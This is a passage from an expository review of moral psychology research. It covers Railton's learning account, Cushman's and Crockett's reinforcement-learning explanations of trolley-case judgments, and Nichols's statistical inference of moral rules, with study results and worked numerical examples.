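This argument shows at most that people could do without innate moral knowledge. Railton grants that every learner must start with something unlearned, and that innate modules may also play a part. The first concession may matter more than he suggests, because a reinforcement learner needs some things to count as rewards and punishments from the start. If infants naturally find other people's suffering unpleasant, then a morally important part of their psychology is innate, even if no moral rule is.

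### Were Julie and Mark reckless?

Haidt attributed the condemnation of Julie and Mark to an inherited disgust at incest, which doesn't change when people learn that everything turned out well. Railton answers with a story about Janet and Matt, also a brother and sister traveling in France, who decide one night that it would be fun to try Russian roulette. Neither is shot. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards.

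Janet and Matt obviously did something wrong, and the happy ending doesn't excuse them, because they had no right to count on it. Railton thinks people judge Julie and Mark the same way, as having risked serious psychological harm and their relationship for an evening's fun. If he is right, Haidt's participants may have been giving their real reasons when they mentioned pregnancy or emotional damage. The interviewer's reply that no harm was done doesn't answer an objection to the risk. Royzman and colleagues compare it to telling someone who condemns drunk driving that this driver got home safely.

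Anyone can say what is wrong with Russian roulette, but many people struggle to say what is wrong with what Julie and Mark did. Railton has to explain this difference between the two stories, and his explanation is that implicit processing is hard to introspect. A simpler explanation is the politeness that Royzman and colleagues noticed in their students.

In the interviews for their second study, the researchers gave 21 students who condemned the siblings a list of possible reasons. The most popular reason, chosen by 12 students, was that sex could have harmed Julie and Mark emotionally; 10 chose the stronger claim that it would. The interviewer then insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. That doesn't change whether the siblings took a risk, but the average number of "could have harmed" reasons endorsed per student fell from 0.95 to 0.14. When the interviewer later pointed out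 the inconsistency to 17 of the students, all of them admitted that they had dropped their reasons without justification. Most explained that they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume that there was no harm. Because the researchers supplied the list, some students may have picked reasons that hadn't occurred to them before. But in 2009, Royzman and two colleagues had found that the harm people perceived predicted whether they condemned Julie and Mark, while their general sensitivity to disgust did not.

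In 2019, researchers tested the connection with risk in a series of online experiments with Americans. They made Julie and Mark first cousins so that condemnation would be less uniform. Among 238 participants, the more likely someone thought the cousins could have caused harm, the more wrong they found the act, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.42 for Haidt's story about the woman who eats part of a donated body. In a second sample, disgust also correlated with both perceived risk and condemnation. These correlations don't establish that perceived risk causes condemnation, since people who already condemn the cousins may exaggerate the danger for that reason.

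The researchers therefore reminded some participants of three things that could have gone wrong, such as the contraception failing or the family finding out. Other participants read about three irrelevant changes to the story, such as a trip to Switzerland instead of France. On a scale from 1 to 7, the reminder raised the average rating of wrongness from 4.57 to 5.04 for the cousins, and from 6.11 to 6.46 for the woman, so thinking about risk makes people judge only a little more harshly. The participants who read about Switzerland still condemned the cousins on average. They may already have sensed the risk, as Railton would expect, or had some other objection.

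In *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), Cian McHugh's group reports that few participants stated a harm-based reason, endorsed it and applied it consistently in other contexts. Even after excluding everyone who had both stated and endorsed a reason, the researchers found people who admitted having none. This is evidence against the view that almost everybody who condemns the siblings has a principle in mind. It is weaker evidence against Railton's view, since he expects people to be unable to state what they are responding to.

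The inconsistency is more of a problem for him, because a person attuned to risk should object to similar risks elsewhere. He could reply that recklessness also depends on what the risk is for, and that people rightly accept dangers in surgery that they wouldn't accept for fun. But if he can always appeal to one more consideration that people sense but can't state, no pattern of answers could count against him. To test the recklessness reading, researchers would have to specify in advance which risks should bother people, and how much. Some of Haidt's other cases also look difficult for this reading. Many people condemn cleaning a toilet with the national flag in private, though it endangers nobody. The evidence so far suggests that risk accounts for part of the reaction to Julie and Mark, and probably for less of the reaction to other harmless offenses.

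### How much trust a learned intuition deserves

Railton wants to restore some confidence in intuition. According to Blumenthal-Barby in *In Defense of Intuition*, he told an audience at Rice University in 2016 that social scientists had become too distrustful of people's intuitive responses. His claim is fairly modest. He thinks an intuition is evidence in roughly the way that a perception is, so it counts for something, but people can have good reason to discount it. A stick half under water looks bent, but people who know about refraction don't believe it is. Infants have to trust their eyes and memory before they have any evidence that these are reliable, since they couldn't gather evidence otherwise. With experience they become more selective about when to trust them. Railton follows Hume in thinking that reasoning also depends on unreasoned trust, so nobody can avoid such trust by relying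 on reasoning alone.

*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* accepts that sophisticated learning produces moral intuitions but argues that philosophers who rely on them in arguments must still give reasons for thinking they are trustworthy. The objection seems right as far as it goes. Foraging animals choose well partly because finding an empty patch shows them that they chose badly, and it isn't obvious how people would find out that a moral intuition was mistaken. Railton responds by looking for learning that is recognizably moral, for instance because it is impartial and concerned with harm to others, without first settling which moral theory is correct.

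Railton gives conscious reasoning a larger role than Haidt did, because everyone learns from a skewed sample. People who compare their intuitions and try to work out where those intuitions came from can pool their experience and may discover one another's biases. Greene agrees that learned intuitions can be intelligent, but he expects them to fail in unusual cases. Railton grants that model-free learning probably contributes to most intuitions. Partly because of informal polls of his students, however, he doubts that habit explains the reluctance to push the man in Footbridge.

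## Cushman and Crockett: habit, reflex and planning in moral judgment

The explanation of Footbridge that Railton doubts comes from two theoretical papers that Cushman and Crockett published separately in 2013. Both kept Greene's idea of competing processes but described them in terms from research on how animals and people learn to make choices. Cushman proposed two ways of assigning value, one to actions and the other to outcomes. Crockett added a third influence, the reflex to hold back when we expect something bad.

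### Valuing acts and valuing outcomes

A person who refuses to deceive George may attach a negative value to the act, because lying is wrong, or to the outcome, because George would get hurt. Cushman proposed that model-free learning produces many of the values people attach to acts, and that people value outcomes through model-based planning.

Planning is easy in a trolley case because the decision tree is so small. Five people die on one branch, and one dies on the other. Anyone who cares mainly about lives, and about equally for each, will favor the sacrifice in both Switch and Footbridge. (Planners can care about other things. Someone who worried mostly about the police could search the same tree and leave the man alone.)

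Model-free learning does not use these numbers. Most pushes a person has given, received or watched, in playgrounds or films, ended with someone hurt and often someone in trouble, so pushing a person has gained a negative cached value. Pulling a lever has no such history, so it has not gained one.

This explanation requires the negative value to belong to the pushing itself. Cushman points out that if people had merely learned that pushing tends to cause harm, this would make no difference in Footbridge, because the story already states that the push will kill the man and that five others will die without it. People who used what they had learned only to predict outcomes would still judge pushing to be the better option.

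If Cushman is right, people should react most strongly to acts that are typical ways of hurting someone. He suggests that muscular force mattered in Greene's experiments because typical harms involve it. He predicted that people would think it worse to push the man with one's hands than with one's buttocks, even if the contact and force were the same. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, describe a similar experiment, then unpublished. Participants pretended to harm someone either in a typical way, such as pulling the trigger of a gun or hitting a foot with a hammer, or in a roundabout way, such as pulling the trigger with a string or dropping the hammer by a rope over a pulley. Their blood pressure rose more when they thought about the typical versions, though the imagined harm was the same.

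### Choosing to harm someone as part of a plan

People judge using the lever more harshly in Loop, where the plan works only if the trolley hits the worker, than in Switch. Their past experience with levers can't explain the difference, since the bystander uses one in both cases. Cushman explains it by extending model-free learning from bodily movements to mental acts.

Someone making coffee may adopt the subgoal of getting milk. If this has worked out well on other mornings, choosing that subgoal while making coffee gains a cached value of its own. The learner doesn't have to represent what the milk is for. Choosing the subgoal "harm a person" has usually led to tears, retaliation or a scolding, so it gains a negative value. The plan in Footbridge includes this subgoal, while the plan in Switch includes only "divert the trolley", with the worker's death as a side effect.

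Cushman estimates that the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect accounts for about half of the difference between Switch and Footbridge. In the 42-country survey, it accounted for 9 of the 30 percentage points between the two cases. Cushman's explanation also assumes that people classify the subgoal in Footbridge as harming someone, because the learned value has no effect otherwise. A bystander could instead think of it as "block the track with something heavy", which has no history of punishment.

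He offers a related explanation for why people think it worse to give someone a fatal poison than to withhold the antidote. The basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions, contain "go" processes that promote an act and "no-go" processes that inhibit it. When punishment regularly follows an act, the learner mainly stores a negative value for doing it, and hardly any positive value for refraining. The thought of poisoning someone can therefore trigger a strong negative value, while the thought of withholding the antidote triggers none. To condemn withholding it, people have to work out the consequences.

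A 2012 brain-imaging study by Cushman and others fits this explanation. People condemned harmful omissions more severely when a set of brain areas associated with cognitive control was more active. The researchers found no such relation for harmful acts. The result is only a correlation, but the theory gives a reason to expect this difference between omissions and acts.

### Learning the value of acts one has never performed

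A model-free learner in its simplest form learns only from its own actions, but few people have pushed anyone off a bridge. Cushman can explain the aversion to pushing in Footbridge by appealing to ordinary pushing, which most children try and then give up as they are punished and see their victims' distress. This doesn't explain why people who have never shot someone in the face also find that repellent.

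Cushman answers that people can learn such values by watching or listening to others. A child might see what a gun does in a film, or hear about it from a parent. In experiments on fear, people who watch someone else receive shocks after a signal, or who are told that shocks will follow it, begin to sweat when the signal appears, and activity in their amygdala increases. People who watch others win and lose also show signs of prediction errors in the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, though these are weaker than when people win or lose themselves.

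The fear experiments show that people can learn from others what a signal predicts, but Cushman's theory is about the value of an act, so the experiments are less relevant than they look. The studies of people watching others win and lose are more relevant to his theory. Crockett cites another study of this kind, which found that people who learned by observation which responses are rewarded used brain structures similar to those used by people who learned by trying the responses themselves.

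### Three votes

Crockett agrees that pushing has acquired a bad value and pulling a lever hasn't, but she also gives a role to Pavlovian reflexes. Something in the story, such as the man's scream or the thought of his body on the track, predicts a bad outcome, and the reflex is to hold back, which in a trolley case means refusing the sacrifice.

In the models Crockett draws on, the values from planning, habit and reflex are simply added up. A formula called a softmax then converts the total into a probability, so that the better option is more likely but not certain. If doing nothing has a value of 0, the formula is

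probability of acting = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

where e is about 2.718. A total of 0 gives 50 percent. The numbers in the following example are invented. Planning gives +5 for saving five people and −1 for killing one, so its vote is +4 for either act.

| Act | Planning | Habit | Reflex | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | +4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 27% |
| Pull a lever | +4 | 0 | −2 | +2 | 88% |

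In this example only the habit differs, but Crockett suspects that physical contact also strengthens the reflex, because people expect more screaming and gore. If the reflex's vote against pushing were −3, the total would be −2 and the probability of pushing would fall to 12 percent.

The model predicts divided opinion, which is what surveys find. But someone free to choose its three numbers can make it reproduce almost any percentage, so researchers can test it only if they can change one vote without changing the others. Crockett gives stress as an example. In other tasks, stress shifts control from planning to habit, and people under stress also make more deontological judgments.

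### Cutting the tree short

Crockett explains the difference between means and side effects by a reflex that affects planning. Searching a decision tree is a series of mental steps, and the prospect of something bad can inhibit those steps just as it inhibits movements. In 2012 Quentin Huys and colleagues reported that people planning a sequence of moves tend to stop exploring it when they reach a loss, even if a larger gain lies beyond, a tendency called *pruning*.

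In each of two cases, the bystander flips a switch and one large man dies. In the first, the switch diverts the trolley onto a sidetrack where the man is standing. In the second, it opens a trapdoor under him, and his body stops the trolley. With the earlier values, a full search of the tree gives +4 in both cases.

Now suppose people cut the tree at the first bad outcome. In the sidetrack case, the man's death and the rescue are on separate branches, because the five are safe as soon as the trolley turns. Cutting away the death leaves the rescue, so flipping the switch is worth +5. In the trapdoor case, the rescue comes after the death on the same branch. Cutting away the death also removes the rescue, so flipping the switch is worth 0.

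Crockett expects pruning to reduce the weight of whatever lies on the branch, though not necessarily to zero. If the weight falls by half, the sidetrack is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 and the trapdoor is worth half of +4, or 2. The sidetrack is still worth more, but by a smaller margin than if the weight fell to zero.

Crockett's explanation requires people to count saving the five as a gain. They could instead count five deaths as a loss on the branch where the bystander does nothing, and one death as a loss on the branch where he acts. No reward would then follow the man's death in the decision tree, so pruning would have the same effect in the sidetrack and trapdoor cases.

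### How to tell the two explanations apart

Cushman and Crockett both predict that people will object more to harm as a means than to harm as a side effect, so the usual trolley cases can't distinguish their theories. But in Cushman's theory, people subtract a fixed penalty for choosing to harm someone, whereas in Crockett's they give less weight to the lives that the harm would save.

Researchers could therefore vary the number of people saved. If it rises from five to ten in a side-effect case, the value of acting goes up by 5 under either theory. In a means case, it still goes up by 5 if Cushman is right, since the penalty stays the same, but by only 2.5 if people prune half the weight. If extra lives affect people's judgments less when the harm is a means, that would favor pruning.

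A second test would have people play a long game in which harming a character is reliably rewarded. A cached value changes with experience, so the players should come to object less to harm as a means, at least in that game. Huys's pruning persists even when it leads to worse outcomes. It also occurs with losses of any kind, so Crockett would expect people to undervalue a plan that requires them to lose their own money before they gain more, even when there is no victim.

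One of Greene's cases is hard for pruning to explain. A bystander on the way to the switch knocks a man off a narrow bridge, and most people accept the man's death, though he falls before the five are saved. If people followed events in order and stopped at the first bad one, they would never consider the five lives saved. Crockett could reply that the decision tree is ordered by cause rather than by time, since the fall does nothing to stop the trolley. Cushman's theory needs no such adjustment, because knocking the man off is not part of the bystander's plan. The two mechanisms are compatible, and people may have both.

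### Recoiling from pretend harm

If people attach negative values to acts, they should be reluctant to perform a violent act even when they know it will hurt nobody. Cushman, Gray and colleagues tested this in *Simulating Murder* (2012) with 108 participants in three groups. One group performed five pretend acts of violence: hitting a pipe under an actor's trouser leg with a hammer, smashing a rubber hand with a rock, firing a heavy replica handgun into the actor's face, drawing a rubber knife across his throat, and smacking a realistic baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do these things. A third made similar but non-violent movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail and cutting a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife.

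The experimenter explained each act, emphasized that it was harmless, and gave participants a minute to contemplate it. During that minute, the researchers measured resistance in the participants' blood vessels, which rises when the vessels narrow under threat. On average, resistance rose by 75 units in those about to perform violent acts, 34 in those about to watch them, and 29 in those about to perform nonviolent movements. The difference was already present in the first minute, before anyone had performed or watched an act.

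The design resembles a devaluation test. The experimenter removed the bad outcome, and the participants' bodies still reacted to the act. That reaction did not control their behavior, however, since only one of the 108 refused every act. The comparison with watching is important because imagining the victim's pain should upset a person in either role. But the person holding the gun, unlike the spectator, would also be to blame if something went wrong. Participants who performed the violence and those who watched it reported equally bad moods afterwards.

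The evidence linking this aversion to moral judgment is weaker. The participants also answered five dilemmas about harming one person to save many, and the more their blood vessels had narrowed, the less they accepted the harm (a correlation of −0.32 among the 71 people with usable data). If an aversion to acting violently were the reason, the correlation should have been strongest among those who acted, but it was stronger among those who watched (−0.49) than among those who acted (−0.36). With about two dozen people in each group, the difference may be due to chance, but the result doesn't support the theory.

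In a separate study, Cushman and colleagues had people count backward by sevens, which is stressful but has nothing to do with harm. People whose blood vessels narrowed more gave lower ratings to pushing someone off a sinking lifeboat to save the rest, though their yes-or-no answers didn't differ. So these measurements may partly reflect a general sensitivity to threat.

### From one's own aversions to judgments of others

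Reinforcement learning concerns how people choose their own actions, whereas moral judgments are often about what somebody else did. Miller and Cushman (2013), in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, connect the two by proposing that people judge an act partly by how bad it would feel to perform it. Someone who hears about a stabbing may imagine holding the knife as well as being stabbed.

Miller and colleagues measured aversion to acts by asking how upset people would be to do violent-looking but harmless things, such as stabbing a fellow actor in the neck with a retractable stage knife. They measured aversion to outcomes by asking about seeing people suffer, such as someone stepping on broken glass. Participants also judged dilemmas in which someone harms one person to save several.

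In the first experiment, with 330 people, the two aversions predicted condemnation of the harm about equally well, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.34. However, participants had answered the aversion questions and judged the dilemmas in one sitting, and the questions about knives and guns may have influenced how they read the dilemmas. So the researchers went back to 93 people who had judged such dilemmas two to three years earlier. Aversion to acts still predicted their old judgments (0.31). Aversion to outcomes predicted them only weakly (0.18) and added almost nothing once the researchers controlled for aversion to acts. In a third experiment, they gave the questions about acts to one group of 73 people and those about outcomes to another, hiding both sets among unrelated questions. The correlations were 0.49 for acts and 0.15 for outcomes.

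This doesn't mean that people ignore suffering. Someone who can't bear to see others suffer has reasons both to spare the one victim and to rescue the rest, and Miller and colleagues suggest that these reasons may cancel out. Their last experiment avoided the problem by using only one victim, a terminally ill man who asks a friend to kill him. One group rated how wrong each of 23 methods would be, from pills to a shot in the head. A second group rated how much each would make him suffer, and a third rated how upsetting it would be to act it out in a film. The suffering and acting ratings were almost unrelated, but each correlated strongly with wrongness (0.68 and 0.66). Together they explained nearly 80 percent of the differences in wrongness between methods.

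The remaining experiment tested how abstract the aversion can be. It included dilemmas in which the agent harms someone indirectly, as a side effect, without stabbing or pushing anyone. Aversion to stage violence still predicted condemnation in these dilemmas (0.31, against 0.38 for dilemmas with direct harm), though less reliably once the researchers controlled for age, gender and religion. Miller and colleagues think people may therefore assign a negative value to something as general as "doing harm", as Cushman's explanation of means and side effects requires. Alternatively, people who dislike stage violence may be more squeamish or cautious in general.

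In *Act versus Impact*, Hannikainen, Miller and Cushman asked people how they judge others. Given two descriptions, 234 people said they ask themselves whether they could have done the same in good conscience, and 373 said they consider the people affected. Social conservatives were somewhat more likely than social liberals to choose the first. But if people have little insight into where their intuitions come from, such answers are weak evidence of how they judge. The correlations with stage violence are better evidence because they don't depend on people explaining their own judgments.

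These studies are good evidence that people attach value to acts as well as outcomes, but much weaker evidence about where those values come from. This is because an inborn dislike of stabbing, a reflex and a cached value could all produce the same ratings.

### Distress cues and psychopathy

Blair's account of distress cues offers one answer to that question. In the 1990s he proposed that humans have an innate *violence inhibition mechanism*, which makes them withdraw when they see signs of distress such as crying or a frightened face. A child who hits another child sees him cry and finds the crying unpleasant. After this has happened often enough, the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant by itself. The child must react to other people's distress to acquire this aversion, but can later feel it without thinking of a victim. This would explain why people recoil from hitting a plastic pipe.

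In the terms used here, Blair's account begins with a Pavlovian response and ends with a learned negative value for an act. In his account, the learner also has something that counts as a punishment from the start, even if no parent intervenes.

The account implies that people who don't react to distress should grow up without the usual aversion to harmful acts. *Putting cognition into sociopathy* (1995) reports that psychopaths do well on tests of inferring what other people think but lack the usual bodily arousal at signs of distress. Either this lack of arousal or their difficulty in learning from unpleasant experiences would keep harmful acts from gaining a negative value. Blair reports that by 39 months healthy children distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting, from breaches of convention, such as wearing clothes meant for the other sex. In 1995 he found that imprisoned psychopaths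 did not make this distinction.

People who are unmoved by others' distress should also care less about harmful outcomes, so the deficit doesn't by itself support a separate value for acts. Patil (2015), in *Trait psychopathy and utilitarian moral judgement*, compared aversion to harmful acts with aversion to harmful outcomes. People with stronger psychopathic traits had less of both, but their weaker aversion to acts, rather than to outcomes, statistically accounted for their greater willingness to kill one person to save more. This agrees with the results from stage violence, but it doesn't show whether these people failed to learn the aversion or were born with a weaker one.

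### Serotonin and the reflex to hold back

Serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, appears to help people hold back when they face a threat. A small drop in serotonin removes this tendency, even when the response has nothing to do with the threat. This suggests a reflex, because someone who was planning would hold back only from responses that lead to punishment.

In 2010 Crockett and colleagues reported that volunteers were less willing to harm one person to save many after taking citalopram, an antidepressant that prolongs the action of serotonin. The difference was confined to dilemmas with vivid personal harm, like Footbridge, and came almost entirely from volunteers who scored high on a measure of empathy. The study, which Siegel and Crockett (2013) describe in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, had 24 healthy volunteers, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.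 On other occasions each volunteer took a placebo and a drug that acts on a different chemical messenger, and neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was which.

Siegel and Crockett suggest that citalopram strengthened the reflex to hold back by making people more responsive to the threatening details of the stories. They support this with a study by Pastötter and colleagues on negative mood. When asked whether it was permissible to harm one person to save many, people in a bad mood were more likely to say no. They were also more likely to say no when asked whether it was permissible *not* to harm the one person, which amounts to favoring the sacrifice. Stronger concern for the victim would have made them more likely to say no to the first question and yes to the second.

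The mood study didn't involve serotonin, and the role of empathy in the drug study fits another explanation equally well. Miller and colleagues point out that citalopram might make the victim's suffering more upsetting. Siegel and Crockett themselves propose elsewhere in their review that serotonin increases the value people place on what happens to others. On that interpretation, citalopram changes how planning contributes to the judgment, and the study provides little evidence about reflexes.

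A later experiment used real electric shocks, which 89 volunteers could inflict on themselves or on a stranger for money. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Psychiatric drugs can affect moral decisions about willingness to harm*, people on a placebo gave up an average of 35p to spare themselves a shock and 44p to spare the stranger one. On citalopram they gave up 60p and 73p. Because citalopram also raised the amount people gave up to protect themselves, it can't only have made them care more about others. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, found that the drug didn't change how painful the shocks felt but did make people more hesitant. Serotonin may well affect both the reflex and the value of avoiding harm. If so, altering it is a poor way to change one without the other.

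### Why refusing to push is more than a habit

Crockett rejects a simple mapping of consequentialist judgments to planning and deontological ones to habit, though she grants that the match looks neat on the surface. In a written dilemma, a stored value for pushing can have an influence only after the reader has worked out who is doing what to whom, which she attributes to the planning system. The reflexive system may also respond to a death that planning predicts, and pruning is a reflex that acts on planning itself. A refusal to push can therefore depend on planning, habit and reflex together.

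Planning can also retrain habits. Crockett refers to a class of algorithms called *Dyna*, in which a learner updates its cached values from imagined as well as real experience. The model-free rat that kept running down the corridor after the food had gone needed three runs before the value of its first move fell below 10. A Dyna rat that has seen the food disappear can imagine the run instead. Each imagined run ends without food and lowers the values exactly as a real one would. After ten imagined runs, the first move is worth about 0.55.

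People might revise their moral intuitions in the same way. Someone who learns that a familiar kind of teasing has been making a colleague miserable can imagine the scene again with this in mind, until the teasing itself starts to feel wrong. Crockett thinks deontological judgments could adapt to a changing world this way. People could also acquire aversions to acts they have never performed or witnessed. But the process depends on the accuracy of the person's model, so someone with false beliefs about an act's consequences could develop a strong aversion to something harmless.

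Cushman has other reasons for not equating deontology with habit. The aversion to incest is directed at an act, but research by Debra Lieberman and others suggests that it comes partly from an evolved mechanism for recognizing kin, which responds to having grown up with someone. The case of Julie and Mark, the usual example of an intuition without a reason, is therefore probably a poor example of a learned habit.

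Explicit rules are a bigger complication. People learn from others' words not to lie, curse or eat pork, and they often apply these rules deliberately. The rules concern acts, yet following them takes the controlled thought that Cushman associates with planning. He suggests two ways to reconcile this with his theory. With practice, a rule may become an automatic aversion. Or consulting the rule may itself be a mental act with a cached value, which people perform because it has had good results before. Both suggestions assume that the person already has the rule, and leave open how a child who hears a few scoldings works out what it covers.

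## Nichols: moral rules inferred from examples

A father scolds his daughter for knocking over a playmate's tower. She might conclude that she mustn't knock towers over, or that she mustn't let them fall, in which case she should also have steadied another tower that was wobbling. Her father didn't say which rule he meant, and parents rarely do. People still tend to settle on the first kind of rule. According to Cushman and Young (2011), numerous studies have found the same preference in moral judgment that people show in the case of the poison and the antidote.

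Cushman and Crockett explain such judgments by the values and reflexes that acts trigger, whereas Nichols, in *Rational rules* (2021), explains them by inference. He argues that children work out what a rule covers from examples, using the same general-purpose statistical learning they use to learn what words mean. He thinks this reasoning is unconscious but mostly rational, and that it requires no history of punishment because parents can tell a child what the rule is. The philosopher Joshua May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, reports Nichols's remark that only a sadistic parent would use reinforcement when words would do. May thinks children need both words and reinforcement. Parents forbid lying without listing the exceptions, and children may come to tolerate white lies partly because nobody punishes them for telling one and because hearing one rarely hurts.

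If people follow rules, they should distinguish between Switch and Footbridge even when nothing in the story is upsetting. In *Moral dilemmas and moral rules* (2006), Nichols and Mallon found the usual difference in judgments in two experiments that used versions of the cases with little emotional force.

### The size principle

Nichols's main tool comes from research on how children learn words. Theresa Lopez (2018), in *Learning Moral Rules*, describes a study in which three- and four-year-olds heard a new word for a Dalmatian. Children who heard it applied to one Dalmatian used it for dogs in general, while those who heard it applied to three used it only for Dalmatians. Three Dalmatians fit both meanings, but if the word meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence that all three examples had spots.

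The *size principle* states this precisely. Among the hypotheses that fit the examples, the one that covers the fewest cases gains the most support, and its advantage grows with every example. If a hypothesis covers a certain number of equally likely cases (its size), then

probability of the examples, given the hypothesis = (1 / size)ⁿ

where n is the number of examples.

Suppose there are 10 kinds of case in which someone causes a certain harm, and 10 more in which someone allows it. The narrow rule "do not cause the harm" covers the first 10, while the wide rule "do not cause or allow the harm" covers all 20. A child hears adults object to three violations, and in each one someone caused the harm. The probability of hearing about those three is (1/10)³, or 1 in 1,000, under the narrow rule and (1/20)³, or 1 in 8,000, under the wide one. The examples therefore favor the narrow rule by 8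 to 1. A child who was equally confident in both rules at the start should now be 8/9, or about 89 percent, confident in the narrow one. That confidence would be 67 percent after one such violation and 97 percent after five.

A child could learn to distinguish between doing and allowing harm this way even if nobody mentioned the distinction. The child could also unlearn it quickly, because if an adult objects even once to somebody who merely let harm happen, the narrow rule no longer fits the examples and only the wide one remains.

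Nichols explains the distinction between means and side effects in the same way. The harms people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee. In May's example, a child can make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or can set off the fire alarm knowing this will make the classmate cry. Someone who has heard adults object only to the first kind of case should infer a rule against intended harm. That rule forbids pushing the man in Footbridge but doesn't cover the worker's death in Switch. But it also forbids the sacrifice in Loop, so it can't explain why people accept that sacrifice much more often than they accept pushing.

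If a still narrower rule were added, against harming people with one's own muscles, the size principle would favor it whenever all the examples involved hitting and shoving. It would favor even narrower rules for the same reason. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites a warning from the original research on words that if a learner gives every logically possible hypothesis the same initial probability, the hypothesis that covers only the observed examples always wins. So the explanation depends heavily on which rules a child considers in the first place.

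The inference also depends on how the examples reach the child. Lopez notes that learners expect examples to be random and representative, and scoldings may not be. Parents can see hitting easily but often miss a failure to help. If they notice only acts, they will scold only acts, even if they believe in the wide rule. Three scoldings for acts would then be equally likely under both rules and give the child no reason to prefer the narrow one. A child who overlooked this would become confident in the narrow rule without good evidence for it.

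### Teaching adults invented rules

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), tested the idea by giving people examples of violations of invented rules and asking which new cases also broke the rule. The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) summarizes the results. When the examples only showed someone causing an outcome, participants extended the rule to other acts and outcomes of this kind, but not to cases where someone failed to prevent the outcome. They applied a rule to omissions only if the examples had included omissions.

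Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that participants needed only a single violation to infer that the rule was about acts. The size principle alone doesn't justify much confidence after one example, so the participants must have expected a rule of this kind beforehand.

Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have learned to expect moral rules to be about acts. This would be an *overhypothesis*, a general expectation about a kind of thing, formed from earlier instances. For example, someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found a single color in each will guess the color of every marble in a new bag after seeing just one. If nine out of ten rules people have met were about acts, they should start with odds of 9 to 1 that the next one will be too. One violation doubles the odds to 18 to 1, or about 95 percent.

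In the first study, participants learned either three rules against producing an outcome or three rules against allowing one. When both groups then learned a further rule, the second group was more likely to think it forbade allowing the outcome. In the second study, learning three rules against allowing an outcome had a stronger effect than learning one. In the third, reading about laws that punish people even for accidents made participants more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents. These results show that experience can change what people expect of rules, but not that the original expectation came from experience, because people might equally have been born with a default that evidence can change.

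People also have to judge acts that no rule mentions. Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, found that participants who learned only prohibitions inferred that everything else was allowed, while those who learned only permissions inferred that everything else was forbidden. These inferences make sense if the teacher is knowledgeable and trying to help, because such a teacher would list the exceptions to the default. Participants who learned one rule of each kind still tended to assume that unmentioned acts were allowed, though less so if the act might do harm.

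In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (2023), Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 adults, who read about mice on a farm with four barns and a rule book containing two rules. Some read that mice must not visit the red barn or the yellow barn. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the permissibility of visiting the green barn at 5.74 on average. Others read that mice are allowed to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and their average rating was 1.93. Another 40 adults read that mice *must* visit those two barns. Their average of 4.02 was not reliably different from the middle of the scale, though they tended to deny that the green barn was forbidden.

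### How closely people follow the statistics

These results don't show whether people's confidence changes by the amount the size principle requires. Partington and colleagues came closer to testing this, using rules that varied in whom they covered. Many real rules cover only some people. The Mbuti of central Africa, for instance, thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers. Several psychologists have taken such rules as a sign of an inborn tribal bias, and Partington and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary inference could produce them.

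The researchers showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, divided into two groups called Hibbles and Glerks. About a third of each group wore ribbons. A video pointed out four ribbon wearers, all from the same group, and said each was breaking the rule. Participants then judged whether a ribbon wearer from the other group was breaking it too. The researchers varied the size of the violators' group. If that group makes up 20 percent of the island, a rule for that group alone covers one fifth as many people as a rule for everybody. Four violations then favor the narrower rule by 5⁴, or 625 to 1. If the group makes up 80 percent, they favor it by only about 2.4 to 1.

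| Violators' group as a share of the island | Learner with no initial preference applies the rule to the other group | Adults who did so |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

The adults' answers changed in the right direction, but much less than they should have. The adults were also far more willing to apply the rule to everyone, the opposite of a tribal bias. Partington and colleagues suggest that people start out expecting rules to be inclusive, but no single starting expectation fits all three rows. If people answer in proportion to their confidence, as the comparison assumes, their initial odds in favor of an inclusive rule would have to be about 240 to 1 in the first row, 10 to 1 in the second and a little over 2 to 1 in the third. It seems more likely that people respond only roughly to the size of the group, or that many of them answered on some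 other basis.

The researchers then tested 120 children between five and eight, using only the 20 and 80 percent groups. The seven- and eight-year-olds limited the rule to the violators' group in 17 of 51 usable trials when that group was the minority, and in 8 of 45 when it was the majority. The five- and six-year-olds did so in 4 of 47 and 7 of 45 trials, respectively, so their judgments were not sensitive to group size. When the children had to put the rule into words, even the younger ones took some account of group size.

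Children also differed from adults in the experiment with the barns. Stegall and colleagues tested 103 children between four and six, and those who heard that mice *have to* go into two barns drew the opposite conclusion from adults about a third. Results from adults are therefore a poor guide to how children learn. Adults have learned thousands of rules, and those who infer that an invented rule is about acts may just be applying a distinction they acquired long before, however they acquired it.

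Young children can make similar statistical inferences in other areas. In a study that Partington and colleagues cite, three- and four-year-olds watched someone pick blue flowers from a box of mostly red circles, and inferred that the person liked blue flowers. Children also show a subtle understanding of rules from about the age of three. To explain that, Nichols needs evidence that three-year-olds make such inferences about the scope of rules, but the ribbon experiments found this clearly only in seven- and eight-year-olds.

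### Innate moral grammar

Nichols's main opponents think that no plausible amount of experience could teach children these distinctions. In *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), the legal scholar John Mikhail proposed that people have a *moral grammar*, a complex and largely unconscious system of rules, concepts and principles. The psychologist Marc Hauser defended a similar view. Both drew on Noam Chomsky's argument that children must be born knowing a lot about grammar, because they learn to speak from such fragmentary evidence.

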